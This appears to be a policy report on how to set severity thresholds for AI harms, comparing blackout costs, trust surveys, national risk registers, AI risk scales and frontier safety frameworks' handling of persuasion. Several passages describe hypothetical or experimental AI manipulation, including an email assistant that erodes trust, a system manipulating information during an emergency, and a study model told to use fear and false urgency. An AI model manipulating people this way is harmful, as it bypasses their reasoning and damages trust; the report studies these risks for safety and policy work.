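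The average value was $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage, $10,435 for eight hours and $13,581 for 16 hours. Stix and colleagues rounded the eight-hour and 16-hour values to $10,000 and $15,000 and used them to approximate long or rolling blackouts. If they had used the one-hour value, even their low case would have cost $2.9 trillion.

Costs also vary widely around the average, so the total can depend more on which customers lose power than on how much power is lost. In a 16-hour outage, each missing MWh costs households $1,091 and small businesses $239,280. The averages imply that small businesses use about 3% of the electricity but account for about half of the cost. If grid operators could cut off only households, the low case would fall from $820 billion to about $90 billion, which is below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions.

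Using these values for three months of blackouts requires the strong assumptions that customers in Paris and Chicago value electricity about as much as customers in Texas do, and that the cost per MWh stays the same from the first day to the last. The cost could fall if businesses buy generators or move their working hours, or rise if food supplies and water systems start to fail. The Brattle Group estimated values for outages of one and three days but warned against using them directly to plan for long outages, because the wider effects on communities and the economy become more important. An outage lasting months is much further from what its survey measured than an outage of one or three days.

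Surveys of this kind also have a bias against poorer people. A family that can't afford to pay much to avoid an outage will report a low value, even if the outage would cause it great hardship. And people may not actually pay what they tell a researcher they would.

The blackout scenario includes public panic and unrest, but the $2.26 trillion covers only undelivered electricity. The total includes secondary harms only if customers had them in mind when they answered the survey. Analysts could add the cost of separate harms, such as injuries in a riot, but they could not add all the income that businesses lost in the blackout, because the value of lost load already includes it.

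In another scenario from the same study, an AI email assistant gradually makes people anxious about communicating and distrustful of one another. To estimate the harm in dollars, Stix and colleagues assumed that anxiety disorders would rise by one percentage point among US adults, or 2.74 million people, and multiplied this by $2,305 in yearly medical costs per person. The total is $6.3 billion a year, less than 0.3% of the cost of the blackout. But if each of those people had moderate anxiety for a year, they would together lose about 364,000 DALYs, or 12,000 death-equivalents at 30 years per death. The dollar estimate is comparatively small because medical costs leave out most of the harm anxiety does. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect measure of severity and suggest that later work could use effects on health or wellbeing instead.

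### What a trust survey can detect

Most measures of trust come from simple survey questions. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, measures *interpersonal trust* by asking whether most people can be trusted, and also asks how much confidence people have in their government. The OECD's trust survey asks people to rate their trust in each institution from 0 to 10, so researchers can distinguish a loss of trust in the courts from a loss of trust in the police. These answers don't show how people will act, since someone who says they distrust the health ministry may still follow its advice on vaccines.

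A change in trust after one event is often too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Suppose a forged health warning spreads widely, and the share of people who trust the ministry falls from 50% to 47% between two polls of 1,000 people. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, but the margin for the difference between the polls is about 4.4 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 4,800 people in each poll. Interviewing the same people twice can help, but only if researchers happened to interview them before the event.

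A loss of trust is also hard to date. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2021. If trust fell between one wave and the next, researchers could not tell from the survey alone whether it fell in the week of a hoax or during a recession two years earlier.

Even a large fall in trust right after an event may have another cause, such as a scandal or an election in the same week. Researchers could compare people who saw a forged warning with similar people who didn't. But people who follow sources that spread hoaxes may already have distrusted the government, which would make the forged warning look more damaging than it was. People who never saw the warning may also hear about it from friends, which would make it look less damaging.

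The reason for counting lost trust also matters. Lost trust could be a harm in itself, because people are worse off when they feel unable to rely on their courts or hospitals. To include this harm in a severity threshold, officials would need to decide how many points of lost trust are as bad as one death, which can't be determined from survey data.

Lost trust can also cause later harm, which is easier to quantify. Suppose a forged evacuation order makes 5% of a town's 40,000 residents ignore the next real one. If there is a 10% chance of a flood, and each person who stays behind has a 1% chance of dying in it, the expected toll is 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01, or two deaths. Each number can be challenged, but the result is in deaths, so it can be added to a casualty count. The 5% is the hardest number to estimate because it requires evidence that people who lose trust behave differently.

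### Trust and COVID-19 infections

The best-known evidence on this comes from the pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, compared infection and death rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates of total infections instead of official case counts because many countries had missed a large share of their cases.

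The researchers first adjusted infection rates for differences that governments could not easily change, such as national income, altitude, population density and the season. They then tested 28 other characteristics one at a time, including hospital beds, health spending, inequality, corruption and trust. With so many tests, some links will appear by chance, so the researchers used a much stricter standard of statistical significance than usual.

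Countries with more trust in government and more interpersonal trust had fewer infections. Official scores for pandemic preparedness showed no such link. If the link with trust is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%) for trust in government and 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%) for interpersonal trust. Trust had no significant link with the share of infected people who died, which makes sense if trust mainly affects whether people avoid infection.

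The ranges don't account for the possibility that the link isn't causal. Bollyky and colleagues call their study an *ecological analysis*, meaning that it compares whole populations instead of individuals, and say they did not design it to identify causes. Countries with low interpersonal trust also tend to have more corruption and inequality, either of which could make an epidemic worse. The researchers tested each characteristic separately, so their results can't show how much of the link would remain after accounting for the others.

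The causation could also be reversed, because some of the trust data came from 2020 and 2021, when a badly handled outbreak might already have reduced trust. *COVID-SCORE*, a survey in 19 countries, found that people tended to rate their government's response lower where there were more cases. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using trust data from 2002 to 2018. It found lower COVID-19 mortality where social trust had been higher, although inequality could explain part of that result.

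Other comparisons differ on which kind of trust helps. *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* cites a study of 127 countries in which trust in government was associated with lower mortality, but trust in society with higher mortality. One suggested explanation is that people wrongly trusted others to stay home when sick.

There is some more direct evidence that trust affects behavior. Bollyky and colleagues found that, among countries rich enough to have plenty of vaccines, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates. They also cite surveys from Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance from others and accept vaccines.

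This evidence makes it plausible that a large loss of trust would lead to more deaths in a pandemic, but it doesn't establish how many deaths a given loss would cause. The 40.3% estimate is for lasting differences between societies, whereas a three-point drop after a hoax might fade within a month. A developer that used the *Lancet* study to estimate deaths from such a drop would get a precise number with almost no evidence behind it.

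### When distrust is justified

A fall in trust can be good. If a health ministry hides the contamination of a vaccine and a journalist exposes it, people should trust the ministry less. A threshold that treated every fall in trust as harm would count the journalist's report as harmful, and could give a developer a reason to stop its model from helping with such investigations. It would also favor governments that keep their failures secret.

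This objection is not just hypothetical, because distrust is linked to corruption. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people who face poverty and a society stacked against them may naturally trust others less. In such societies, raising trust without reducing corruption could leave people more exposed to officials who mistreat them.

The objection rules out using the level of trust as a measure of harm, but it is weaker against counting trust lost through a false belief. If residents stop trusting a flood agency because of an order it never issued, their distrust rests on a mistake. Researchers could tell a random half of the residents that the order was forged, then compare how much trust recovers in each half. The extra recovery among those told would roughly measure how much of the distrust depended on the false belief, but not how much of that belief to attribute to AI persuasion.

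Many cases will involve both justified and mistaken distrust. If the agency takes three days to deny the forged order, residents may reasonably conclude that it is slow in an emergency, and learning that the order was fake should not change their minds. Some of the distrust left after the correction would then be justified, but some might be a lingering false impression, and a survey could not easily separate the two.

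Distrust can kill people even when it is justified. A resident who has good reason to doubt the agency, ignores a real warning and drowns belongs in the flood's death toll, just like one who drowns after being fooled by a hoax. But much of the responsibility for the first death lies with the agency.

### Counting lost trust only once

If officials count the loss of trust after the forged order because it would lead residents to ignore a real warning and die, and later add those deaths, they count the same harm twice. Adding a fall in a company's share price to its lost profits is the same mistake when the price fell because investors expected those losses.

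The solution is to treat the early figure as a forecast and replace it later with the actual count. In the earlier example, officials would start with two expected deaths. If a flood came and 20 people died because they no longer trusted the agency, officials would record 20 deaths, not 22. If the forecast covered only that flood season and no flood came, they would replace it with zero. A developer could make this correction in an amended incident report, if the flood deaths counted as part of the same incident.

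Lost trust may also do harm in itself. A town whose residents no longer believe official warnings may be worse off even if no flood comes. Other figures may already include some of that harm, for instance if residents become anxious enough to count as psychological casualties. To account for the rest, officials could report the survey result alongside the casualty and cost figures without adding it to either. They could also report the survey's margin of error and whether trust recovered after a correction.

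## Scales that combine deaths, money and social harm

A government deciding whether to spend more on floods or on election interference has to compare unlike harms. Reporting lost trust alongside casualty figures avoids a dubious conversion but doesn't provide that comparison. The UK and the Netherlands compare such harms using scores, and Switzerland uses monetary values. Researchers have also built scales for AI that place deaths, financial losses and social collapse at matching levels.

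### Scores in the UK

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from river flooding to attacks on satellites.

The department responsible for a risk first describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. It then estimates the harm in seven areas. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, lists these as human welfare, public behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each area gets a score from 0 to 5, depending on how widespread, severe and long-lasting the harm could be. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the estimates.

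According to an older internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments filled in a spreadsheet with figures for each indicator, such as the number of deaths or evacuees. A central team in the Cabinet Office converted these figures into scores so that a department couldn't exaggerate its own risk by choosing a generous scale. The behavioral dimension had two indicators, public perception and public outrage, and a separate group of behavioral scientists advised the government on them.

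The UK counts psychological harm in two places. Mental illness counts as a casualty under human welfare, while anger and changes in behavior have their own dimension. A forged warning that terrified a million people without injuring anyone could score high on the behavioral dimension but would score zero on the US distress index. Secondary deaths may not count, because the human welfare dimension includes only deaths "directly attributable to the incident", which might exclude an evacuee who died in a shelter.

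The Cabinet Office combined the seven scores into one overall score in 2023. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions now drive the result. How the scores are combined matters a lot for an event that does only one kind of harm. If the forged warning scored 5 for behavior and 0 for everything else, it would look trivial under a plain average (about 0.7) but catastrophic if the highest score were used.

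Giving the highest score the most weight makes sense because the register's impact scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the harm instead of adding a fixed amount. If each step meant ten times as much harm, an event that scored 3 on two dimensions would do a fifth as much harm as an event that scored 4 on one. Adding the scores would wrongly rank the first event higher, with 6 against 4.

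A risk that causes only panic might still never be scored. Under the older method, risks that scored 0 in several dimensions were unlikely to qualify for the assessment. Officials could also set a risk aside if they had too little evidence to assess it, as is often the case with lost trust.

Harm that appears in a later emergency is also hard to include. The older method scored only single events, but departments had to note *compound risks*, in which one event makes another much worse without sharing its cause. The method paper's example is a cold spell during a fuel shortage. A forged evacuation order that leads residents to ignore a real flood warning a year later would also fit. Departments would record the connection, but the extra flood deaths would not raise the forgery's score.

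The 2026 edition added a risk of interference in democracy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that this includes attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of voters and "deterioration of the online information space". The government treats AI as a *chronic risk*, a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years, so the register does not list it. Officials assess chronic risks with a separate method, but they also have to show how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies in the register. A forged flood warning could therefore affect a score in the register, while a slow decline in trust would belong mainly in the chronic risk assessment.

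### Classes and weights in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's national security risk assessment starts with the interests the government wants to protect, which are territorial, physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. A network of institutes, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, carries out the assessment. Its scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Geïntegreerde risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2019), defines social and political stability as a climate in which individuals can function undisturbed and groups can live together well under the democratic rule of law.

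Analysts write a scenario for each threat and grade its effect on each interest, using one or more criteria. *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the later guide from the Dutch public health institute (RIVM), has five classes of severity, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), and five classes of likelihood.

Social and political stability has separate criteria for disruption of daily life, damage to the democratic system, and socio-psychological impact. Socio-psychological impact covers emotions such as fear, anger, grief, panic and apathy across the whole population, including people who only follow an event in the media. People can count even if they don't show their feelings.

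This is a much broader idea than a psychological casualty. It would cover millions of viewers frightened by a forged report of a faraway chemical attack, but also viewers who were disappointed or angry for an evening and then went to work as usual. A high class for socio-psychological impact therefore doesn't mean that many people became ill.

Analysts combine the letters into one score by converting each to a number, multiplying it by the weight of its criterion, and adding the results. Suppose classes A to E are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and there are ten criteria with equal weights that sum to 1. A panic that gets an E for socio-psychological impact and nothing else scores 8.1, as does a flood that gets only a D on each of three other criteria. If officials gave socio-psychological impact twice the weight of each other criterion, with the weights still summing to 1, the panic would score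 14.7 and the flood 7.4.

The weights express how much people care about each interest, so no experiment can show which weights are right. But analysts can repeat the calculation with different weights and see whether the ranking changes. If the panic outranks the flood only under one set of weights, the ranking depends on a political choice.

Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, has used a related scale for threats to the European Union that describes lost trust in words. At the mild end, people are dissatisfied with politicians, but the foundations of society are unharmed. In a more serious class, some member states have regular conflict between groups, or their people have almost no trust in national and European politicians or institutions. In the next class, the same kind of breakdown occurs in nearly all member states.

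These descriptions are easier to apply than a drop measured in points on a trust survey, since a collapse of trust across a country would be obvious. But they are so coarse that a fall in trust from 50% to 47% after a hoax and a fall from 50% to 35% would both be at the mild end.

### Francs in Switzerland

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection measures damage with 12 indicators and converts all of it to money. Three indicators concern people: deaths, injuries and illnesses, and the number of people who need assistance. One covers damaged ecosystems, and two cover economic losses. The other six concern society, including interrupted supplies, weakened public order and lost confidence in the state.

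Experts estimate the damage on each indicator for a given scenario. Analysts then multiply each estimate by a fixed price per unit, meant to reflect what society would pay to avoid one more unit of that harm, and add up the results. They can then compare the total cost of a power failure, for example, with that of an earthquake.

Deaths are easy to price this way because they can be counted. Lost confidence has no natural unit, so experts choose from written descriptions that differ in how deep the loss is and how long it lasts. If a death were priced at 5 million francs and a serious loss of confidence lasting several weeks at 500 million, the loss of confidence would count as much as 100 deaths.

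An advantage of this method is that it can add different kinds of harm together. An incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in lost property would fall below both thresholds in California's law, but a Swiss analyst would add the price of the deaths to the property loss. The method also makes the value judgment visible, so anyone who thinks that 100 deaths are far worse than several weeks of distrust can point to the price and propose another one.

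A total in francs is less objective than it looks, because it may combine a market price for ruined buildings with an official's judgment about confidence in the state. The indicators can also overlap, so analysts have to avoid counting a closed factory under both interrupted supplies and economic losses. Mental illness has no indicator of its own, so it counts only if experts include it among injuries and illnesses or among people who need assistance.

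### Six levels of harm from AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale for AI developers and regulators. The scale is adapted from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor core and how likely each one is. An assessor traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, then picks one band for the harm's severity and another for its probability.

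The scale has six severity levels. The table gives the minimum figures for each level, along with the ratios they imply.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more | Social disruption | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Large protests that disrupt the economy | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Riots and violence in several cities | $10 million |
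| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Widespread rioting or martial law | $10 million |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Several states severely destabilized | $1 million |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 (probably a misprint) | Social order breaks down in dozens of countries | $10 million |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | Widespread collapse of civilization | $0.8 million |

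Wisakanto and colleagues derived the death figures from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. They started with 21, which they rounded to 20 for the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Multiplying 21 by the next Fibonacci number, 34, gives 714, which they rounded to 700. Multiplying 714 by 55 gives 39,270, or roughly 40,000. Multiplying by 89 and then by 144 gives about 3.5 million and 500 million.

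Each level therefore begins at a larger multiple of the one before it. Wisakanto and colleagues justify this by arguing that the effects of AI can cascade through society, from local incidents to threats to civilization. They chose the sequence's starting point to give the levels practical sizes. The formula doesn't use data on past disasters, so it can't show that 700 deaths is a better boundary than 500 or 1,000.

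They then translated the deaths into equally severe amounts of other harms. At four of the six levels, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage. The $40 billion at level 4 is probably an error for $400 billion, which would give the same ratio. Elsewhere, the paper describes a level 4 harm as equivalent to $500 billion in losses, which supports this correction because the examples for lower levels, such as a $20 million theft at level 1, tend to be close to the bottom of their level.

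At level 6, the same ratio would give $5 quadrillion for 500 million deaths. That is more than all the wealth in the world, so a lower figure makes sense there.

The employment figures similarly equate about 300 people out of work for a year with one death, which values each lost year of work at around $33,000. At that rate, level 5 should begin at roughly 1 billion people, but the printed figure is 15,000, which is lower than the figure for level 3. An assessor who used the printed figures for levels 4 and 5 could put an economic harm in the wrong level.

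Wisakanto and colleagues give no conversion rate for social disruption. Their table puts riots in several cities at the same level as 20 deaths, but they don't derive one from the other. The match may seem reasonable, but someone else could as reasonably put the riots a level higher. The level also doesn't depend on how many people the riots affect or how long they last, both of which affect the UK's scores.

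Psychological harm has no row. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider effects on people's minds when they trace how a model could cause harm, but an assessor who found such an effect would have to convert it to deaths or dollars to give it a level. For example, half a year of moderate anxiety for 100,000 people is about 222 death-equivalents at 30 DALYs per death, which would put it at level 2.

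In one of the paper's examples, a system spreads false beliefs by strategically manipulating information during an emergency. It reaches level 3 because it causes thousands of casualties, so the same manipulation would rank lower if people were frightened but unhurt.

Unlike a severity threshold, this scale includes probability. Assessors combine the severity and probability bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. A tragic harm with at least a one-in-ten chance gets a 5, and so does a severe harm with a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100. A developer could use this to compare a likely panic with an unlikely massacre, once it had decided how severe the panic would be.

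### CSET's categories

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an AI harm framework by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase in 2023. It distinguishes *tangible* harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from *intangible* ones, such as violations of privacy or damage to democratic norms. An analyst using it has to identify who was harmed and which AI system was involved, and find a direct link between the two.

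Sorting incidents into categories of harm helps researchers describe them consistently and keeps researchers from omitting intangible harms just because nobody can price them. But the categories don't show which of two incidents in the same category was worse. To rank them, researchers need severity levels within each category. A later survey of AI experts used such levels.

### The 2026 Delphi study

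In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the harm from 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

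The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of eligible experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. An expert who thought a risk would probably do moderate harm but might be disastrous could put 70 points on the middle level and 10 on the highest.

They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carried on as they were, adding no measures aimed at AI. In the second, they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

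The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm: injury or death, lost money, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, and violations of people's rights, of democratic norms and of privacy. Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from CSET's framework and from work by Simon Mylius. The table summarizes four of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
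|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Less than $10,000 | Slight irregularities | Moderately offensive content at most |
| Minor | Injuries without deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Hate speech, or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands |
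| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Nationwide disinformation and unrest |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Global breakdown of truth and trust |

With no added measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The chance was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Among the five risks with the highest average severity, the next highest chances were for power centralization (18.0%) and competition between developers (16.6%).

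The fifth was false information, at 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. "False information" means errors that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot. The study treated deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality as separate risks. It also put persuasion among the dangerous capabilities and grouped targeted manipulation with fraud. Neither the 12.8% nor any other single figure in the study is therefore an estimate for harmful manipulation.

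Practical measures reduced the expected severity of every risk by about half a level or slightly less. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. It was also 12% for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and power centralization. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts of every specialty to name up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence came third with 22.1%, just ahead of the loss of a shared reality at 21.6%. Experts see damage to public beliefs as a leading concern, but most companies barely mention it in their thresholds.

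### What the 12.8% means

The study's 12.8% figure for false information is the experts' estimate of the chance of any catastrophic outcome on the scale, not specifically of a million deaths. One expert might have pictured a million deaths from bad medical advice, while another pictured $100 billion in losses from bad business decisions, and both could have put the same number of points on the highest level.

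These two outcomes are far apart. $100 billion is only about a thousandth of annual world economic output, so a technology that more than a billion people use could plausibly cause losses of that size through ordinary mistakes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, for example because money was easier to quantify.

They also warn that the descriptions at a given level may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The lower levels have the same problem. Election interference is a "minor" harm, at the same level as the loss of $10,000, and systematic voter suppression is at the same level as a single death.

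The financial boundary was originally $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey found this too low because some AI risks may already cost more than that each year, so Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion. They did not change the level below, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion do not fall into any level.

The scale can also count harm that builds up over many incidents. One expert thought that even with practical measures, it would be hard to keep the damage from discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that would add up to $100 billion, the boundary for a catastrophe. The total could come from millions of separate decisions about jobs and loans, which California's law would be unlikely to treat as one incident.

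The experts' estimates might be too high for other reasons. Some experts volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be unusually worried about AI. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so these estimates are not directly comparable with the experts'. The confidence interval around 12.8% reflects disagreement among the experts and would not reveal an error that most of them shared.

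The scale's ten kinds of harm do not include psychological harm, even though Saeri and colleagues wanted a scale that could apply to it. An expert who foresaw millions of people becoming anxious or dependent on chatbots had no column for this and would have had to put it under another heading or leave it out. The scale covers lost trust better, but the word "trust" appears only at the highest level, as part of a global breakdown. If a health ministry lost the confidence of half its country, an expert would have to grade the harm by analogy.

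### The price of a death in each threshold

Most AI thresholds give one figure for deaths and another for money. Dividing the money figure by the number of deaths gives the financial loss that counts the same as one death. The table lists this ratio for three thresholds that companies or legislators have adopted and for the two scales.

| Threshold or scale | Deaths | Money | Implied dollars per death |
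|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (low end of both ranges) | 2,000, including grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million |
| xAI, August 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 to 3.5 million | $10 million to $35 trillion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

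The US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024. The dollars-per-death ratios for SB 53, xAI and most of Wisakanto and colleagues' levels are reasonably close to this. OpenAI's ratio is about seven times the department's figure, and the Delphi study's is less than a hundredth of it.

These ratios are implied by thresholds that can be met by either the death figure or the money figure alone. California's legislators did not decide that a death was worth $20 million, and they may have picked 50 deaths and $1 billion simply because both are round numbers that sound serious. OpenAI's ratio is especially loose because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are ranges, so it could be anywhere from about $20 million to $500 million per death.

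The ratios still show which kind of harm reaches a threshold more easily. At $13.7 million per death, SB 53's $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths, somewhat more than the 50 that the law requires. OpenAI's $200 billion is equivalent to about 14,600 deaths, so a purely financial disaster has to be around seven times as bad as a deadly one to count. In the Delphi study, financial harm reaches the threshold more easily, since its $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths, less than 1% of the million needed on the physical scale.

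A high ratio therefore makes it harder for economic disruption to count. Some people will think this is right because death, unlike a company's losses, is irreversible. But the choice should be deliberate, and none of these figures comes with an argument for the ratio it implies.

The ratio would matter even more if officials used it to add psychological harm to financial losses. The earlier example of moderate anxiety came to about 222 death-equivalents. That equals $4.4 billion at SB 53's implied rate, more than four times the law's limit for property losses. It equals $22 billion at OpenAI's rate and only $22 million at the Delphi study's rate. Officials would have to choose a rate openly before combining distress with money, because the result could differ a thousandfold depending on which existing threshold they took the rate from.

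## Keeping persuasion from absorbing every other harm

Even if officials agreed on how much distress or lost money equals one death, they would still have to decide how much of a disaster's harm to attribute to AI persuasion. People act on what they believe, so counting every harm that would not have happened but for a chatbot would include almost any harm that followed from a belief it had helped to form.

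A persuasion category without limits would overlap with almost every other category in a safety framework. Suppose a model writes an email that tricks a hospital employee into revealing a password, hackers use the password to shut down the hospital's computers, and patients die. A company could record the deaths under cyberattacks, because hackers broke into a network, or under persuasion, because the employee believed a lie. If it recorded them under both, it would count each death twice.

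OpenAI has already moved social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access or information, from one category to another. In 2023, it tested social engineering as part of persuasion. In 2025, it dropped the persuasion category and mentioned social engineering under a model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own, such as cyberattacks.

Excluding persuasion altogether causes the opposite error, because deaths in a panic over a forged chemical warning would then belong to no category.

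### How persuasion left the frameworks and came back

In December 2023, persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model by comparing its output with human persuasion. It reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of effort, while a model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

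| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns, scams and targeted phishing |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

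OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards, so a high rating for persuasion could have blocked a release. But the levels describe how strong a message is and don't specify how many people it might hurt. The category could also stretch to cover other harms. Its critical level includes stealing secrets, which could equally count as a cyber risk.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion when the company removed that category in April 2025. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed societal solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will continue to restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and to investigate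 influence operations.

OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm but did not explain which of its five criteria persuasion failed. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concludes that only the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy could explain the decision. It accepts that there is less need to prepare for harm that society can fix after it starts. But persuasion might be impossible to fix because the people it had persuaded would not want to undo it. This is a good objection when the false belief is a lasting loyalty to a political movement. It is weaker for a forged evacuation order, because few people want to go on believing in a chemical leak that never happened.

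Other critics objected for different reasons. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, a researcher who argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian countries. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

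An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He considered persuasion difficult to test before release, and less well defined and less clearly harmful than weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold based only on the ability to change minds would count that as a danger too.

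Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it said put DeepMind's earlier research on the mechanisms of manipulation into practice. A model reaches this level only if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in "identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Because the definition includes harm, it avoids one problem with OpenAI's old scale, on which a model could reach the top level without anyone getting hurt.

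Google still called this level exploratory in April 2026 and warned that it might change substantially. Its framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or specify how much a belief has to change.

In the EU, the argument was about whether companies should have to assess such risks at all. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had led work on the AI Act objected to the third draft of the Code of Practice because it made assessing various risks to democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". CSET notes that the final version requires companies to assess harmful manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomed this but called the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation.

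The Code also led OpenAI to list harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, 13 months after the company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI has no tiers or severity estimates for harmful manipulation and prefers to monitor it after release. The EU's AI Office is also interested in monitoring, and in July 2026 it discussed with the Code's signatories how data on real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

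Monitoring can show that someone used a model to write 10,000 false posts, but not whether anyone who read them stayed home in a flood.

### What DeepMind's manipulation study measured

DeepMind itself ran the most detailed test of harmful manipulation so far. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion relies on evidence and sound argument.

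Participants first rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards that favored one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.

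Afterwards, participants rated their view again and made decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, talk to a financial or health adviser, or give up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

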